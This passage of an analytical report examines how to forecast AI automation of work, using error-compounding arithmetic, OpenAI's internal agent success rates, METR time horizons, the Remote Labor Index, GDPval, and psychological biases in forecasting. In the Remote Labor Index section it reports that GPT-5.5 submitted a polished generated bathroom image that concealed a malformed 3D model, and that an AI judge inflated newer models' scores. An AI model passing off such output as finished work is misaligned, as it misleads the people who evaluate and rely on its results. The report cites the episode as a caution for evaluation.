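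That figure assumes no error can be repaired. If the system or a checking program catches and fixes a share r of the errors, the success rate per step rises to p + (1 − p) × r. The table applies this formula to a 20-step job.

| Success per step | No errors fixed | Half fixed | 80% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.6% |

Fixing 80% of errors helps this system as much as raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99%. Recovering from errors is easier in software, because an agent can run the code, read the error message and try again. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier or emailed the wrong client often can't undo the mistake, so the first column is a better guide for that kind of work.

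Errors also tend to cluster in difficult jobs, which makes an estimate that assumes independent errors too low. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but the system completes 48% of the 20-step jobs, because it completes 82% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. A firm that can tell them apart could give the system only the easy jobs.

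### Human checking and bottlenecks

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks automates less than 46% of the work, because someone still has to check which tasks succeeded. Suppose a three-hour task takes 10 minutes to explain to an agent and 30 minutes to check, and a person redoes it from scratch if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the person spends an average of 40 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or 2 hours 17 minutes, which saves 24% of the time. The saving is 57% at a 79% success rate and 3% at 25%. Delegation breaks even at 22%, which is the 40 minutes of explaining and checking divided by the three hours.

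The calculation assumes that the check finds every failure and that a failed attempt contains nothing useful. The first assumption is doubtful because, according to TechRadar, work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. The second is too pessimistic, since a person can often repair a partly correct attempt faster than they could redo the work.

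Companies' own measures can hide this human work. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) explains that "leads" means the model can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, so a forecaster who treated 26% as the share already automated would start with far too high an estimate.

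The time a person still spends on a job also limits how much faster it can get done. If a share f of the original working time goes to AI, and each hour handed over still costs c hours of explaining and checking, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f × c)

If AI takes over 80% of the working time and needs no supervision, the speed-up is 1 / 0.2, or fivefold. It can't go higher, even if the AI finishes instantly, as long as the other 20% takes the same time as before. If each hour handed over needs 12 minutes of supervision, the speed-up falls to 2.8. Without the supervision term, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

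The limit can change because firms rarely leave the rest of a job as it was. A research team with cheap agents might run ten experiments instead of spending a week choosing the best one. The remaining work can also grow, since ten experiments produce more results to read. In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It expects computing power to be another constraint.

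OpenAI's report gives examples of both progress and bottlenecks. Agents have become good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. But high-level planning still accounts for a minimal share of what the agents write. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day. This is not equivalent to almost six extra researchers each, because most of the agents' time goes to work that was not the only thing holding research back.

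### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's November data are the most detailed public evidence on these steps inside a company. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also breaks success down by type of task, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds the rates for technical questions and for building environments. The last two columns show two invented teams that divide their tasks differently.

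| Type of task | Agents' success rate | Share of Team A's tasks | Share of Team B's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 10% | 40% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 20% | 30% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | 30% | 10% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| **Average success** | | **42%** | **62%** |

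The same agents succeed on 42% of Team A's tasks and 62% of Team B's, so a forecaster who knows only an average success rate should find out whose tasks it describes. To forecast hours saved, the forecaster should weight the success rate on each type of task by that type's share of working time, because a team may answer fifty short questions in the time it takes to build one environment.

The success rates in the September report are estimates, because OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past sessions as successes or failures. Task length was also an estimate of how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear, along with data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out unclear sessions can change the success rate substantially. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but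 the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

In the September data, a task could also count as a success if a human helped. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, whereas the November report describes tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so a forecaster shouldn't combine their figures into one trend.

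OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If half of the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are code for running models, agents succeed on 52% of the tasks at the rates in the table. If researchers learn from experience and raise the share of monitoring to 70%, the success rate rises to 63% with no improvement in the agents.

The bias can also make improvement look smaller than it is. A researcher whose agent now handles simple three-hour tasks may start giving it difficult ones, which holds down the success rate at that length. OpenAI reported in September that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common. Without a fixed sample of tasks that every model attempts, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

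The agents are clearly useful despite their failure rate. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Both questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that an agent can be valuable before it can work unsupervised.

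### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

The writer and technology investor Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same figures. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Converting benchmark scores into METR's 80% time horizon gives results 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. He estimates that the *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon is growing slowly.

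A gap between time horizons on tests and on real tasks need not delay automation for long. Naam acknowledges that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five, which would take 20 months if real-task horizons doubled every four months. The growth rate therefore matters more than the present gap for forecasts several years ahead.

OpenAI's published success rates are enough for a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to the two rates for each month, using the geometric mean of each task-length range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

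| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0-fold |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The same four success rates imply that the length of task agents can complete doubles every five months at 50% success and every 19 months at 80%. Progress looks fast when measured by how often agents complete a three-hour task, but slow when measured by the length of task they can complete four times out of five. The doubling times differ because success rose more, in log-odds, on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success against task length, so a given increase in success now requires a larger cut in task length.

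The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any the two rates cover. If success on the two-to-four-hour tasks in October had been 44% instead of 46%, the 80% length would be 9 minutes, and at 48% it would be 26 minutes. Errors in OpenAI's estimates of task length would also flatten the curve and make the 80% length look too short. Naam had a longer series than these four rates, but a claim of slow growth at 80% would be better supported by success rates for tasks of 10 to 60 minutes and an estimate of how accurately OpenAI's classifier judges their length. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.

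Part of the gap in level arises because the two sides measure AI against different people. METR's human times come from capable newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers on repairs to METR's own software. If OpenAI's time estimates describe researchers who know the project, a similar adjustment would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold, which at the top of that range would leave a gap of about threefold. He also converted index scores to get the benchmark figure in his comparison. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured in the spring, about three hours for Mythos Preview, is only 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though models had improved by October.

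Naam makes a strong case against the common mistake of assuming that a system with a nine-hour time horizon can do nine-hour jobs at a company. His claim that AI is improving much more slowly at real work is weaker. It may be right for work that needs 80% reliability without supervision. But where staff can check results easily and an agent is worth using at 50% reliability, OpenAI's figures suggest growth nearly as fast as on METR's tests.

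### Tests made from real work

Some of the gap between test results and real work comes from how researchers choose the tasks. Nathan Witkin's criticism of METR starts from five differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones: its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, seldom penalize a single mistake, and take place in an environment that changes only when the system acts on it. A METR time horizon is therefore measured on tasks that let a system recover from mistakes in ways that an agent handling payments could not.

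METR also scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. Witkin points out that no model tested in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. That would give a more realistic estimate of current ability, but Kwa and colleagues found that success improved at a similar rate on both halves, so the choice of half affects a projected trend much less.

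Witkin's other objections concern the data. Of the 35 families of tasks he could match to METR's largest source, 21 had tasks or solutions that were already public, so models may have seen them in training. The human times for those tasks come from about three successful attempts each, by people recruited mainly through METR's staff and paid by the hour. Witkin thinks hourly pay encouraged them to work slowly, though METR also paid bonuses for speed. If all the human times were off by the same proportion, every model's horizon would shift by that proportion and the doubling time would not change. Public solutions are more likely to distort the trend, because newer models may have seen more of them.

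Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He is close to right about the level of automation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* similarly notes that the tasks miss much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. But the trend does not seem to be only an artefact of METR's tasks, because tests made from paid work also show a lot of progress.

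#### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web development. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. People compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

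The best system scored 2.5% at the index's release in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The index has only 240 projects, so the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5's score runs from about 12% to 21%. Marcus's prediction was about Mythos, a different model, but Fable 5's score suggests his limit of 20% was reasonable and his more tentative limit of 10% was too low.

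The score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, a gain of 2.0 in log-odds. The same gain again would take it to 58%, but a forecaster shouldn't count on that, because some of the increase was a one-off gain in elicitation. The testers also improved the harness by giving agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises each draft.

Cost also matters. The testers capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every attempt reached the cap, each success would cost about $950, while the average project paid $600. The comparison is rough, because attempts can cost less than the cap and the projects AI completes may pay more or less than average. It also leaves out the cost of identifying the 16% of attempts that succeeded.

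The testers tried to automate that last job by building an AI judge and tuning it until it agreed with people's overall scores for earlier models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but the 3D model was malformed, which a judge could only notice by opening it in the right software. The gap between the AI and human scores is a reason for caution about any success rate from an AI grader, including OpenAI's, because a grader that scores old models accurately and new ones too high will exaggerate the trend.

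Agents' success on the index did not fall as the professionals' working time rose, and may have risen slightly. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate a time horizon for the index. For mixed remote work, a forecaster should start from success rates by type of project. They can't apply the formula for independent steps by treating each hour of human work as another step.

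#### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives a much higher figure. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy and were written with professionals who average 14 years of experience. Experts compare the documents, slides, spreadsheets and diagrams that AI systems produce with a professional's version. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, won or tied 13.7% of these comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a result Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*.

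GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with professionals on real kinds of work, yet the GDPval result is 28 times as high. Most GDPval tasks involve producing office documents from complete instructions, whereas many projects in the index require specialised visual or audio software. The forecaster needs to know which test is closer to the job in question. GDPval is the better starting point for an analyst who turns a clear brief into slides, while an architect's assistant does work more like the freelance projects in the index.

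The 70.9% figure does not measure how much of even the analyst's job GPT-5.2 could automate, because people still have to write the brief and spot the 29% of results that are worse than a professional's. Lee notes that workplace goals can change during a task and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. OpenAI has said it plans tests with more interactive workflows.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, put Opus 4.8 first in a ranking based on GDPval, with a score of 1890. The score compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how close any of them is to a professional.

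### Adoption by firms

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly. They distinguish advances in AI methods, the development of products, and the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and much more once they rearranged the building around many small motors and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for similar reasons, even if the methods improve quickly.

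Safety concerns slow adoption further where errors can do serious harm. One of their examples is a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in an independent study. Hospitals learn from such failures to run their own trials, which take time. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor has also welcomed METR's newer, more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

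Offices may adopt AI faster than factories adopted electricity. A factory had to buy motors and sometimes put up a new building, whereas a firm can give its staff a coding agent over its existing internet connection. Agents may also do some of the reorganising that adoption requires, for instance by connecting old software systems. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, which is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption. But a firm can spend a lot on AI without changing how it works, so revenue is weaker evidence of automation than of adoption.

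Surveys of firms fit this mixture of fast adoption and limited effects. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) finds that businesses in every region and sector it covers are still adopting more AI and planning to spend more on it. S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026* subtracts the percentage of firms that report fewer employees because of AI from the percentage that report more, regardless of how many jobs each firm cut or added. The result was −5 points for the past year and −2 for firms' expectations for 2026. Larger firms increasingly expected to lose jobs on balance, while small and medium-sized ones still expected to add them.

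Broader statistics show less evidence that AI is transforming the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 aggregate signs of such a transformation, and seven of them showed no evidence of it in May. The report also finds that employment trends across occupations are related to how much people use AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they use it as an aid. How people use AI may therefore matter more for job forecasts than how many people use it.

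In software, a large increase in one kind of output can lead to a much smaller increase in what reaches customers. In the MIT and Wharton study of GitHub developers, releases rose by only 20% despite the huge increase in code. The bottleneck formula gives the same 20% if AI removes about 17% of the work behind each release. Review, testing and deciding what to build would account for much of the remaining work. Developers may also have put more into each release, in which case the count misses some of the benefit. METR's first developer trial also supports measuring finished work, because participants felt faster while working more slowly.

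Economists and AI experts often disagree about the economic effects of a given level of AI capability, and a single forecast of growth or employment can't show that disagreement. Ezra Karger and colleagues therefore asked both groups for forecasts under different rates of AI progress in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Even if AI advanced rapidly, economists typically expected growth to rise moderately, far short of the economic explosion some AI researchers predict.

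A forecaster can use the same method for a single industry. Suppose the question is whether insurers will cut clerical hours by a fifth by 2030. The forecaster gives scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress chances of 50%, 35% and 15%, and puts the chance of the cut in those scenarios at 5%, 15% and 45% respectively. The overall forecast is 14.5%. If strong new test results change the chances of the three scenarios to 25%, 40% and 35%, the forecast rises to 23%. The chance of the cut within each scenario stays the same, because the tests don't measure how quickly insurers reorganise. It should change when, for example, an insurer reports that it has stopped checking most of its claims by hand.

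## Biases in judging AI progress and the methods tested against them

The insurance forecast depends on six judgements, three about how fast AI will progress and three about how insurers will respond. Psychologists have found that people often get such judgements wrong in a predictable direction. Some biases lead forecasters to predict too little AI progress or to predict it too late, and others lead them to predict too much or too soon. Most of the experiments dealt with epidemics, student essays or court cases, so a remedy that worked in them may not work on AI questions.

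### Anchoring on the present level

People who estimate an unknown number tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

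In an AI forecast, the anchor is usually the current best score. Unlike the random number from the wheel in the classic anchoring experiment, this score is relevant, and a forecaster should start from it. But forecasters who adjust too little from it will forecast too low when scores are rising fast. A startling new result can push forecasts too high. In AI Digest's survey, o3's result moved the FrontierMath forecasts from too low to slightly too high. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because o3 also gave respondents real information about the pace of progress.

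Starting from an outdated score does not always lead to a low forecast. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, even though some respondents had started from the score before o3. Epoch AI thinks they used the old score because the organisers didn't update it until several weeks after the survey opened.

Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) tested a remedy for anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just seen or heard. They asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Experts who heard the higher price valued the car about 1,040 marks higher on average. The difference was about 350 marks among experts who first gave reasons why the mentioned price might be wrong. An AI forecaster can list reasons why next year's score might be far from today's, though the car experiment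 doesn't show how much this would help.

### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for its value five years later. At the same growth rate, it would have exceeded 20,000, but ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct figure.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to people's extrapolations of exponential growth. If a series grows as e^(bx), people continue it roughly as if it grew as e^(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. For example, a two-hour time horizon that doubles every four months will reach 16 hours after one year and 128 after two, but someone with a β of 0.2 would expect about 3 hours and 4.6 hours. As the title indicates, a longer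 series does not correct the error, so adding more AI models to a chart may not help.

The same bias appears in household finance. Suppose a shop sells $1,000 of furniture for twelve monthly payments of $100. Because the debt shrinks every month, the extra $200 amounts to an annual interest rate of about 35%, though it looks like 20%. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found that most Americans underestimated the rate in questions like this, and that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. The correlation doesn't prove that the bias caused the borrowing.

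People may give low answers because they have seen many seemingly exponential trends level off, rather than because they miscalculated. Participants had good reason to doubt that pollution would multiply by 2.7 every year. A forecaster who expects AI progress to slow should therefore calculate the projection without a slowdown first, then subtract an explicit amount for the slowdown, so that readers can distinguish the argument from the bias.

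#### Doubling times

An experiment in March 2020 tested whether people estimate growth more accurately when it is described by its doubling time. Without a calculator, 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, estimated how far a disease would spread in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. Some saw the daily growth rate and others saw the equivalent doubling time.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rate | Median answer, doubling time |
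|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing from the faster rate to the slower | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

When growth was fast, 90% of students who saw the growth rate answered too low, compared with 67% of those who saw the doubling time. Most students also thought others would underestimate the growth, so knowing about the bias did not prevent it.

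AI forecasters can easily adopt this remedy, because METR already publishes doubling times and other growth rates are simple to convert. The last row of the table shows that students underestimated the effect of slower growth even more often than they underestimated growth itself, and that doubling times helped less. People may likewise underestimate how much a lasting slowdown in AI development would reduce capability several years later.

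#### Graphs and instruction

On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, exponential growth becomes a straight line that people can extend by eye. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* mentions that the *New York Times* defended its logarithmic charts of deaths by saying they help readers visualise exponential growth.

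Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic graphs, estimates were close to correct when cases grew by an average of 31% a day. Volunteers underestimated most with linear graphs whose vertical axis ran to 10,000, as it might to fit a worse outbreak elsewhere. That axis flattens the early part of the curve, just as a linear chart of AI time horizons flattens the differences between older models once one recent model is far ahead.

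Logarithmic graphs cause other mistakes. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave students graphs of imaginary outbreaks in three countries. Asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% answered correctly from the logarithmic graph and 60% from the linear one. Asked to read off a value, 42% were right with the logarithmic graph and 86% with the linear one. On the logarithmic graph, the point lay midway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, where the value is about 300, but many students chose 500. Similarly, a point midway between one hour and ten hours on METR's chart means about 3.2 hours, not 5.5.

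Students who had to predict a number guessed too low from a linear graph and too high from a logarithmic one. An AI forecaster should therefore use a logarithmic graph to check whether growth is steady and a formula to calculate the forecast.

Half the students in that experiment studied computer science. Before any instruction, they were more confident than the language students but no more accurate. Two slides of explanation helped both groups with the linear graph, but helped the computer science students more. For a question whose correct answer was 640, their average answer rose from 414 to 615, while the language students' rose from 282 to 406. Everyone received the slides, so some of the gain may have come from making a second attempt. Technical training may help people learn to correct the bias without protecting them from it beforehand.

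Other trials of instruction have had mixed results. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues significantly changed some Americans' estimates of growth by telling them that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Lammers and colleagues also reduced the bias by having people work through intermediate steps. But Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations, tables or short graphical lessons failed. In an experiment on financial decisions, participants were willing to pay an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, although the spreadsheet, which helps only people who enter the right formula, did not improve their answers.

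Inverting the series also seems to reduce the bias. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports a considerably smaller bias when people saw a falling series instead of a rising one. A forecaster could express a time horizon as the number of times a person must hand over new work in a 40-hour week. A two-hour horizon means 20 handovers, and successive doublings of the horizon reduce that to 10, 5 and 2.5. None of these experiments used AI data, but the arithmetic is the same.

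### Plans, demonstrations and human-like skill

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects have. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days, which was still too short.

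The same bias can make a team predict too early a date for the AI system it is building. To correct the bias, the researchers had students recall how earlier assignments had gone and apply that experience to the current one. About 60% then finished by their predicted date, compared with about 30% of students without this instruction. Outside observers tended to predict dates that were too late. The method therefore suits a developer forecasting its own product, but may make an outside sceptic's forecast worse.

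Demonstrations also push forecasts up, because a single vivid case can outweigh much better statistics. Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett (1977) found that when psychology students chose courses, a few face-to-face comments from other students influenced them much more than average ratings from a whole class. In AI this bias consistently favors high forecasts, since companies choose which demonstrations to publish. Later medical experiments found that patients' stories had less influence when people also saw a treatment's success rate as a picture. Forecasters could do the same for AI by asking how many attempts were behind a demonstration and drawing the failures next to the successes.

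People also infer too much from one human-like skill. A person who can explain a contract clause clearly can usually find it in the contract too, but an AI system may not be able to. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 judgements of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing an AI system succeed or fail on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with too much. In experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the explanations expressed as much doubt as the model's internal probabilities implied.

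Both experiments concern what people believe about present systems. A forecaster who overestimates the range of things a system can do now will start the forecast too high, and even a perfect estimate of the growth rate won't correct that. Forecasters can correct it by testing the related skills the job needs instead of inferring that the system has them.

### Interest and group loyalty

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied how having a stake in an outcome affects people's predictions. They gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and had them negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both students also predicted what a judge would award. Although accurate predictions earned a bonus, plaintiffs predicted about $22,000 more than defendants on average. When the researchers had students list the weaknesses of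 their own side's case, the difference fell below $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle dropped from 35% to 4%.

Self-interest can bias AI forecasts in either direction. A company raising money benefits if people believe its systems will soon do more, while a human translator benefits if people believe they won't. Todd's finding that company leaders were generally too optimistic is consistent with self-interest, but the leaders may also have committed the planning fallacy or seen more successful demonstrations than outsiders did.

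Group loyalty can have a similar effect. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how unemployment had changed. Small payments for correct answers reduced the difference between the parties by more than half, which suggests that some people had been supporting their side rather than saying what they believed. Payment is less likely to help when forecasters sincerely believe the wrong answer. The experts in METR's first developer trial expected large time savings despite such payments.

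Knowing who someone works for is also a poor substitute for checking their argument. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Loyalty and interest also affect who answers a survey. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers might have subjective experience. They warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider this likely or important. A larger sample recruited through the same networks would have the same problem.

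### How the wording of a question changes the forecast

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades, even without an obvious bias. AI Impacts has asked some researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked others when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the work, whether or not employers adopt them. AI Impacts published its latest results, from a December 2024 survey, in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

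| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore hardly be later than the date for all tasks, let alone by 56 years. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large, though differing definitions and questions may contribute. The order of the questions may matter too, because respondents considered particular jobs, and one they expected to be among the last automated, before giving a date for all occupations. That draws attention to the hardest cases, whereas "every task" may bring to mind a generally capable machine.

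A gap of this size suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind and formed one from whatever the question made them think about. Neither date should be treated as accurate to within a few years. The direction of change is more reliable than its size. Both dates moved earlier in each of the last two surveys, but between 2023 and 2024 one moved by five years and the other by 18.

The question's wording matters even to someone planning only five years ahead. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2027, but they didn't give a 10% chance that it could do all occupations until 2037. A planner who prepares for anything with a 10% chance of happening within five years would have prepared based on the first forecast but not the second.

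AI Impacts also asked some researchers for the year by which the chance would reach a given percentage, and others for the chance by a given year. The second version tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years for the same definition. A forecaster can run this test alone. Someone who names 2030 as the year by which an achievement has a 50% chance of happening, but a week later gives it a 30% chance by the end of 2030, has made two inconsistent forecasts and needs to find out which reasons they overlooked in each.

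These surveys also have a sampling problem. About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied, and AI Impacts analysed responses from 1,580. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

Wording can mislead readers as well as respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics found such an error, according to the comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The survey asked experts what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but the report presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The two can differ greatly. An expert who is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" and 80% will choose something slower may give rapid progress almost no chance of being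 the majority's choice.

### General methods and their measured effects

The best evidence for training forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned some of them to a lesson of about an hour on probability, common biases and how to choose a reference class. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the lesson improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years.

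The questions were geopolitical, and there seems to be no comparable randomised trial on AI capabilities. Even if the full 11% improvement carried over to AI questions, a badly wrong forecast would still score poorly. The superforecasters' Brier score on the olympiad question in 2022 would have improved from about 0.95 to 0.85, still far worse than the score for answering 50%. They also already had much more practice than an hour's lesson can give.

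#### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting adjusts a plan's estimates using the errors in similar past plans. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, helped develop a version that the British government adopted for transport in 2004. For a new railway, this version added 40% to the planners' estimated cost to give an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to give an 80% chance. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with two standard techniques on data from completed projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and duration.

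Those tests used projects with many close precedents. The closest evidence on AI is the trend rule's success in the 2022 tournament. That result supports outside views in general, but it doesn't show how well people choose a reference class for an AI question. The method also works only if the plan hasn't already been corrected for past delays. If a developer has already added six months because its earlier releases were late, adding the average delay again will make the date too late.

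#### Considering the opposite

The car valuation and lawsuit studies show that listing reasons against one's own view can reduce bias by two-thirds or more, but accuracy on ordinary estimates improves much less. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) asked people for the dates of historical events, then had some of them assume their answer was wrong, consider why, and answer again. Averaging the two answers reduced error by about 4%, while people who answered twice without this instruction gained almost nothing.

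Two or three good reasons are enough for this method, and trying to list many more can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, because they took the difficulty of finding ten as evidence that there were few.

The closest test on an AI question measured how much people changed their minds, not how accurate their forecasts were. In a project whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, people worried about AI and sceptics spent about two months examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. People who disagree this strongly may need evidence from events,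 or a question that resolves sooner, before they change their minds much.

#### Breaking a question into parts

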